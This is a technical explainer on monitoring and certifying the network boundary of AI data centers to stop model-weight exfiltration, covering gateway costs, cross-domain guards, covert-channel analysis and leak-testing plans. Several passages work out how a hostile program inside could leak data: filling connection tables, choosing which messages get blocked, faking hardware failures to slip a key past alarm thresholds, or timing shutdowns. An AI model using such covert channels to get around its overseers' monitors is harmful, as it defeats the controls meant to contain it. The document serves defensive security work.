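| What to store for a year | Who stores it | Volume | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per packet | Verifier | 200 PB | €3.6 million |
| One hash per 100 packets | Verifier | 2 PB | €36,000 |
| Full records with wrappers | Prover | 1,260 PB | €22.5 million |
| Token numbers only, at 17 bits each | Prover | 13 PB | €240,000 |

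Storing only token numbers works if the prover can rebuild the wrappers exactly. These figures leave out servers, electricity and backup copies. The prover would want backups, since a record lost to a broken drive looks the same as one the prover withheld.

The gateway hardware is cheaper still. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, Cankaya priced equipment for 60 terabits per second, a hundred times the expected traffic. About 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each total $885,000. Colossus 1, an xAI data center of that size, cost about $9.3 billion. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, so they are harder to sabotage in advance because the manufacturer does not know what the circuit will be.

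That estimate covers materials for capturing and hashing traffic, not guards, spare units or the verification cluster. Replaying 1% of the example facility's answers would take 400 to 670 GPUs, which would cost $19 million to $31 million at Colossus 1's average cost per accelerator. That is far more than the gateway would cost, though a verifier could check a much smaller sample.

Spare gateways would be worth buying. Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 accelerators could earn $100,000 a day, so an hour without a connection would cost the whole site over $3 million.

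### Prototypes and criticism

The Secure Gateway Device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but their only implementation is the 39 Mbit/s Python simulation. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hardware test of the complete device. Cankaya notes in a later overview that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, and that the arrangement of mutually suspicious processors still needs engineering tests and simulated attacks. The researchers expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

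The closest hardware test so far covers only the hashing. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British hardware firm Amodo Design, describes an attempt to hash a 400 Gbit/s stream on a server with a 32-core processor. Two of the three families of hashing methods tested, AES-GMAC and SipHash, kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none kept up when packets were 512 bytes or less. A specialized network processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, reached only about 162 Gbit/s because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. The engineers left FPGAs for later work.

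The two faster methods do not suit this gateway well, because they depend on a secret key. Amodo Design sees an advantage in keeping the key only in the verifier's hardware, since the prover then could not forge a valid fingerprint. But in the Secure Gateway Device, the prover has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key too. Neither method is designed to stop someone who knows the key from constructing two records with the same fingerprint.

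The third method, BLAKE3, needs no secret key, but it kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. It is faster on large inputs, so hashing 100 packets together would speed it up as well as make their contents harder to guess. The server would still have trouble receiving so many small packets, which is another reason to put many tokens in each packet.

Larger trials have begun. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Neither project is described as a test of the Secure Gateway Device, but both could show whether its parts work with real traffic and against determined attackers.

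*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that also avoids relying on the other side's hardware. Its gateway records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the verifier later asks the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden data in the output. The paper too describes a planned prototype rather than a finished one.

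Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with such systems, the parties to an agreement would still have to trust declarations of computing power, monitoring hardware, inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman was criticizing a plan to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, but most of the objection also applies to a single building. Splitters and hashes can replace trust in the other side's chips, but physical monitoring is still needed to check that no hidden cable bypasses the gateway. When a record fails to match its hash, a memory error and a deliberate deception can look identical, so the two governments need to agree in advance on who investigates and what evidence settles the matter.

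## Certifying and testing the boundary

Governments have long used cross-domain guards to connect classified networks to less trusted ones, and have developed ways to approve these guards and to search a design for covert channels. The guards do some of the same work as a gateway at the edge of an AI facility. Operators of AI facilities can therefore draw on much of this experience, although guards usually handle far simpler traffic than a model's answers.

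### How a guard works

An ordinary firewall forwards packets that satisfy its rules. A guard extracts the content, checks it and sends a fresh copy, so the original packets never cross. Under the design principles in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, an outgoing message would pass through these steps:

1. A proxy on the protected side ends the sender's connection and extracts the message.
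2. The guard unpacks the message, including any files embedded in it, and rebuilds it in a standard format. Anything that the format does not define disappears.
3. A checker compares the result with a schema, which is an exact list of the permitted fields and values.
4. Further filters check the security label, look for malware and confirm that the sender may release this kind of data.
5. A release process confirms that the message went through every filter, for example by checking a digital signature from the software that coordinates them.
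6. A one-way link carries the message to a second proxy, which opens a new connection to the recipient.

Suppose a facility sends out a maintenance report every minute, containing a component number from 0 to 9,999, one of 16 status codes and a 200-character comment. The comment could hide up to 1,600 bits. If the schema omits the comment, the report can take only 160,000 forms. It then carries at most log₂(160,000), or about 17 bits, which limits the leak to 0.3 bits per second. Rebuilding the message closes a smaller leak, in which a sender signals by choosing whether to write the number 7 as "7", "07" or "7.0".

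If a message fails a check, the guard blocks it without sending an explanation outside, since an error message could reveal something about the protected network. A hostile program could still signal by choosing which messages fail. If it could get one in a million of the example facility's 800,000 answers per second blocked, those choices could carry about 17 bits per second to accomplices who knew which answers to expect. The operator therefore needs a limit on rejections as well as on leaks.

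Some guards also require a person to approve each release. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they become less reliable as the data gets longer or arrives more often. It also wants administrators' duties divided so that no one person can alter a guard from end to end.

### Raise the Bar

In the United States, guards that protect classified information come under a program called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the program also covers guards sold for export. Green Hills Software, a vendor, says the first requirements date to 2018 and that a January 2022 White House memorandum made agencies report their progress toward meeting them.

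The detailed requirements are on a government network, but the industry sums up the design rules with the acronym RAIN, which appears in Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*:

- Redundant: at least two filters can stop the same threat.
- Always invoked: every message goes through every filter meant for it.
- Independent implementations: the redundant filters do not share code, so one bug cannot defeat both.
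- Non-bypassable: there is no route around the filters.

A second filter helps most when its failures are unrelated to the first's. If two filters each miss one hostile message in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 10,000. If their misses all come from a fault in a shared software library, the second filter adds nothing. Even separately written filters may fail on the same difficult messages, and a hostile sender will look for those, so the real benefit is probably between these two cases.

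*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department briefing, describes four phases of approval. First, an agency confirms that it needs a guard and decides whether to buy, modify or build one. Next, engineers document the design, and a government-approved laboratory tests any new or changed guard. The agency then installs the guard and tests it on site, because a sound device can still be connected or configured badly. After approval, the agency must patch and monitor the guard and renew its accreditation every year.

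A full laboratory assessment takes time because it covers all of a guard's features, including those the customer does not plan to use. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement *X-ARBITOR* describes months of rigorous testing before the laboratory's guard joined the approved list. Adam estimates that developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, the vendor Owl Cyber Defense expected the program to affect cost and performance and to drive some suppliers out of the market.

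That schedule is a problem for AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. If engineers began designing a guard at the end of 2026, it would be ready no earlier than the end of 2028.

### Searching a design for covert channels

Laboratory tests can miss a channel that nobody thought to test. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide describes systematic ways to look for covert channels in a design. One, the shared resource matrix, lists the operations each party can perform and the resources those operations affect. The analyst writes M where an operation modifies a resource and R where its result depends on the resource.

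A simplified matrix for a gateway that allows outsiders to open connections might look like this:

| Operation | Connection table | Buffer space | Gateway running or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine inside opens a connection | R, M | – | R |
| Machine inside sends a packet | R | R, M | R |
| Machine inside sends malformed data | – | – | R, M |
| Customer outside opens a connection | R, M | – | R |
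| Customer outside receives an answer | R | R | R |

A column is suspicious if someone inside can modify the resource and someone outside can read it, which is true of all three here. The analyst also has to look for indirect effects. If a full buffer slows the gateway, a customer can tell when the buffer is full by measuring the gateway's speed.

The analyst then discards flows that the security policy permits, that reveal nothing useful, or that connect a party only to itself. The remaining flows are potential channels. To show that one is real, the analyst must find a sequence of operations that sends a message through it.

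The matrix is only as accurate as the system description it is built from. A matrix built from the manuals of the Secure Xenix operating system missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, compared with an automated analysis of the source code. Applying an earlier method to the same system by hand took two programmer-years. These results are a strong reason to keep a gateway's software small and to let evaluators read the source code.

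A stricter method, noninterference analysis, tries to prove that one party cannot affect what another sees. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with a request from *Y*, and let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with all of *X*'s inputs deleted. *X* does not interfere with *Y* if, for every *w*,

output to *Y* after *w* = output to *Y* after *w*/*X*

A gateway that sends packets of equal size on a fixed schedule could meet the noninterference condition for an observer who sees only the timing. The content of the answers cannot meet it, because customers want answers that depend on what happens inside the data center. A proof of noninterference can therefore cover the headers and schedule but not the text.

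### Estimating one channel

The connection table shows how to estimate a channel's capacity. Suppose the gateway refuses new connections when its table is full. A program inside can fill the last place to send a 1 or leave it free to send a 0, and an accomplice outside can try to connect. For channels like this, the National Computer Security Center gives a simple formula:

*B* = 1 / (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ + 2*T*꜀)

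Here *T*ₛ is the average time the sender needs to set the resource, *T*ᵣ is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit, and *T*꜀ is the time a computer needs to switch between their programs. If the programs run on different computers, there is no switching time. With 10 ms for setting and 40 ms for reading, the channel then carries 1/0.05, or 20, bits per second and would leak a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds.

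The Center describes three ways to handle a channel:

- Eliminate it. If the gateway uses only permanent connections, nothing inside can affect whether an outsider's attempt to connect succeeds.
- Limit it. The gateway could wait one second before reporting a refusal. This costs honest users little, because they rarely encounter a full table.
- Audit it. The gateway could record every refusal and alert staff when there are too many.

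The delay is less effective than it looks. If half the signals are refusals, a bit takes 0.55 seconds on average, and the simple formula gives 1.8 bits per second. But the sender can use the slow signal sparingly. The exact capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* solves

*x*^(−0.05) + *x*^(−1.05) = 1

The two exponents are the times in seconds that the fast and slow signals take. The result is 3.1 bits per second, which the sender achieves by making only about one signal in ten a refusal. The Center warns that the simple formula can be misleading when a delay affects only some signals, as it does here. The two methods agree closely when the signals take similar times. For one channel in Secure Xenix, they gave 47.3 and 47.6 bits per second.

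Auditing also has limits, because a full table may just mean that the service is busy, and a sender can disguise the pattern. If the sender encrypted the leaked data, investigators cannot read it from the log, but the log can help them estimate how much leaked.

Small channels also have to be added up, because a leakage budget covers their total. If the operator divides the connection table among 50 processors and each leaks 3.1 bits per second, together they leak about 156 bits per second. The official US criteria of the time did not require evaluators to add up channels, although the Center recommended considering it.

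### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The developer writes a document called a security target that states what the product must do, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against it. The standard's term for leaks through covert channels is "illicit information flows." In the security target, the developer can commit to keeping these flows below a stated capacity, eliminating some or all of them, or monitoring them. These commitments are optional, so a buyer has to read the security target to find out whether the certificate covers covert channels.

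EAL7, the highest of the standard's seven assurance levels, requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design and extensive testing. Few products are simple enough to reach it. Those that have include the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT and the Interactive Link Data Diode from the Australian company Tenix.

Even an EAL7 certificate leaves the operator with risks to manage. It applies to a particular version in a particular configuration, so it offers no protection if somebody installs the diode backwards or runs a second cable around it. The standard does not specifically cover radio emissions, and the certificate does not limit what the diode carries in the permitted direction.

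### How far this carries over to an AI facility

Guards work best on narrow formats. The Australian Signals Directorate gives fixed-format military messages and business files as typical uses, and notes that confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. An AI facility's logs, status codes and replies to administrators can be narrow enough for a guard if the operator simplifies them.

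Model answers can have a very simple format. If the facility sends only token numbers from a vocabulary of 100,000, the schema is "a 17-bit number below 100,000", which a chip could check at full speed. But encrypted weights written as valid token numbers would also pass, so replay verification has to filter the content.

Human review does not scale. If each reviewer read one answer per minute, the example facility would need 48 million reviewers working at once.

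Certification is also hard to maintain because US guards have to go back to a laboratory when their design changes, and an AI company may change its models and software many times a year. The operator can reduce this conflict by keeping everything that depends on the model out of the certified device. A gateway that handles fixed-length token numbers on a fixed schedule can work the same way for every model. The replay servers do depend on the model, but they can sit behind the gateway's hardware rate limit, so a mistake in their software cannot raise the maximum leak.

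The rule of independent filters applies well here. A hardware cap on the data rate, a header scrubber and replay verification work so differently that a single bug is unlikely to defeat all three. However, they are only partly redundant. If replay verification fails, the scrubber cannot stop a message hidden in the text, and the rate cap still lets data leak as fast as the facility needs to send its legitimate answers.

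### Standards for AI data centers are still drafts

Raise the Bar applies to government systems, so a private AI company has no equivalent approval to apply for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centers for frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, concludes that established standards and guidelines for securing them are lacking.

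Later standards can build on the draft, which recommends logging customers' queries and the model's responses, monitoring traffic continuously, and building verification into a facility from the start. It also suggests rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security sites. But it does not discuss covert channels, data diodes, or cross-domain guards, and it sets no leakage limit or test. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026.

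Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires tests for data theft in addition to the outbound cap, but it lets each organization decide how often to run them. Its open questions include what the bandwidth thresholds should be and how to provide backups for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail.

Their draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify a facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt it, because the certifier's employer loses money every day the facility stays closed. Until an outside body can certify these facilities, operators could at least hire independent testers and let them choose the tests.

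### A test plan

Covert channel analysis gives a calculated leak rate, and tests show whether the equipment behaves as the analysis assumes. The National Computer Security Center accepts estimates of a channel's rate before treatment but requires actual measurements afterwards. A plan for an AI facility could include these tests:

1. Testers place random data on a machine inside and try to get it out through each known channel. Random data does no harm if it escapes, and is easy to recognize outside.
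2. They run the gateway twice with the same schedule, random numbers and incoming traffic, first with the machines inside idle and then with them as busy as possible. The headers, packet sizes and release times outside should match.
3. They search for open connections and hidden signals around the building, as well as on the monitored links.
4. They plant altered answers without telling the security staff, and record how many the monitors catch and how quickly the staff respond.

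The second test applies the idea of noninterference. Testers don't have to guess how a sender might encode a message, because any difference seen outside the boundary is a warning, but the test covers only the traffic they try.

Testers should run the first test on an otherwise idle gateway, since other traffic adds noise that could hide a leak. They should then repeat it under heavy load, when the gateway is most likely to miss its schedule.

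### Measuring a leak close to zero

A test cannot show that a leak is exactly zero, but it can put an upper limit on the rate. Suppose testers send *n* random bits, one per packet, and a receiver outside guesses each one. If the receiver is right a fraction *p* of the time, and 0s and 1s are equally easy to guess, each packet carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

This is zero when *p* is exactly one half. A test with *n* bits cannot distinguish one half from a slightly higher value, so the testers have to allow for the highest value consistent with the result. If the receiver gets exactly half the bits right, the 95% upper limit on the leak is about 2/*n* bits per packet. At the example facility's 400 million packets per second, this gives:

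| Test bits | Highest plausible share guessed correctly | Upper limit on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 78 kbit/s |
| 1 million | 50.08% | 780 bit/s |
| 100 million | 50.008% | 8 bit/s |

A test with 10,000 bits would appear completely successful without ruling out a leak 31 times the prudent budget of 2.5 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. A million bits is enough to check this one channel against the budget, and sending them at full speed takes a fraction of a second.

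The limit applies only to the signal that the testers tried. If the measured rate is higher than the calculated one, the analysis is wrong. If it is lower, the defender should keep using the calculated rate, because a cleverer sender might do better. Testers who try 100 signals should expect about five of their 95% limits to be too low, so they need a stricter confidence level for each one.

A simpler rule works for alarms. If the monitors catch all of *n* planted answers, the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate for similar answers is below about 3/*n*. With 300 planted answers, that limit is about 1% if the monitors catch them all and about 2.1% if they miss two.

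The amount of data leaked also depends on how quickly staff respond. If replay verification fails and the facility leaks 400 Mbit/s, 30 GB will get out in the ten minutes staff might take to close the link. That is 3% of a 1 TB model, but it is enough to contain a small model in full.

### How often to test

The right interval between tests depends on how fast a failed defense would leak data. If the gateway stopped replacing source ports, a facility that opened 1,000 connections per second would leak 14.8 kbit/s. Leaking a 1 TB model would take 17 years at that rate, or about two months if the model were compressed 100-fold. A monthly test would therefore find the fault in time to protect the weights, but keys would need a faster check.

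If the gateway stopped putting packets in a canonical order, one link could leak the same model in 3.6 hours, or in about two minutes if the model were compressed first. Occasional tests are too infrequent to guard against this, so a separate device outside the gateway has to check the order continuously. This is easier than ordinary network monitoring because the correct traffic is known in advance. Every window should contain the same number of packets, with the same sizes and in the assigned order, and a single deviation is enough to raise an alarm.

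Hardware failures are harder to judge because some are genuine. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate implies about 96 failures a day at the example facility. If failures are independent, the daily count will exceed 125 on only about two days in a thousand, so 125 is a reasonable alarm threshold. A prover who faked ten failures a day, each carrying 13 bits, could leak a 256-bit key every two days and would set off this alarm on only about 3% of days. Over 30 days, however, the total would be 300 above the expected 2,880, which is more than five standard deviations. The operator should watch monthly totals as well as daily ones. Real failures often come in clusters, so both thresholds would have to be somewhat higher.

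### Retesting after a change

Any change can reopen a channel. Adam distinguishes full assessments, tests of everything that has changed since the last one, and tests of fixes for problems that an earlier assessment found. An AI facility could use a similar division:

- New gateway software or rules: repeat the header, timing and planted-data tests.
- A new model, processor type or version of the serving software: measure again how often honest answers fail replay.
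- Building work, new cables or a new maintenance contractor: search the perimeter again.
- A fix for a failed test: repeat that test and any others that the fix could affect.

Installing a security patch without testing it may open a leak, but waiting leaves a known flaw in place. If the operator has a spare gateway, engineers can patch it and run automated tests on it before swapping it in. Meanwhile, the operator can keep the old gateway running, or close the link if the flaw is serious.

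### Signs that a defense has failed

| Defense | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Closed paths | Traffic on an unlisted line, or a test machine inside that reaches the internet |
| Shielding and noise | A receiver outside picks up a test transmitter |
| Data diode | Any signal in the forbidden direction |
| Cross-domain guard | A released message that lacks proof of passing every filter |
| Header scrubbing | A field that differs from its constant or from the agreed random number |
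| Re-timing | A packet outside its slot, or a window with the wrong number of packets |
| Replay verification | A rise in mismatches, or a planted answer that nobody flags |
| Outbound rate cap | A separate counter records more data than the cap allows |
| Records for inspectors | A missing hash, or a record that does not match its hash |
| Limits on failures | Too many interrupted answers, rejected messages or hardware faults |

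A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. The operator can check by planting harmless violations at random times, perhaps once an hour, and confirming that the monitor reports them. For the continuous checks outside the gateway, the operator should insert the violations into the monitor's copy of the traffic so that they never enter the real link.

When a genuine sign appears, the gateway should block outgoing traffic until staff find the cause. A hostile program may be able to signal by triggering this shutdown, but each shutdown carries little information if restarting takes hours and needs a person's approval. If the program can choose any one of 3,600 seconds to trigger it, one shutdown carries about 12 bits.
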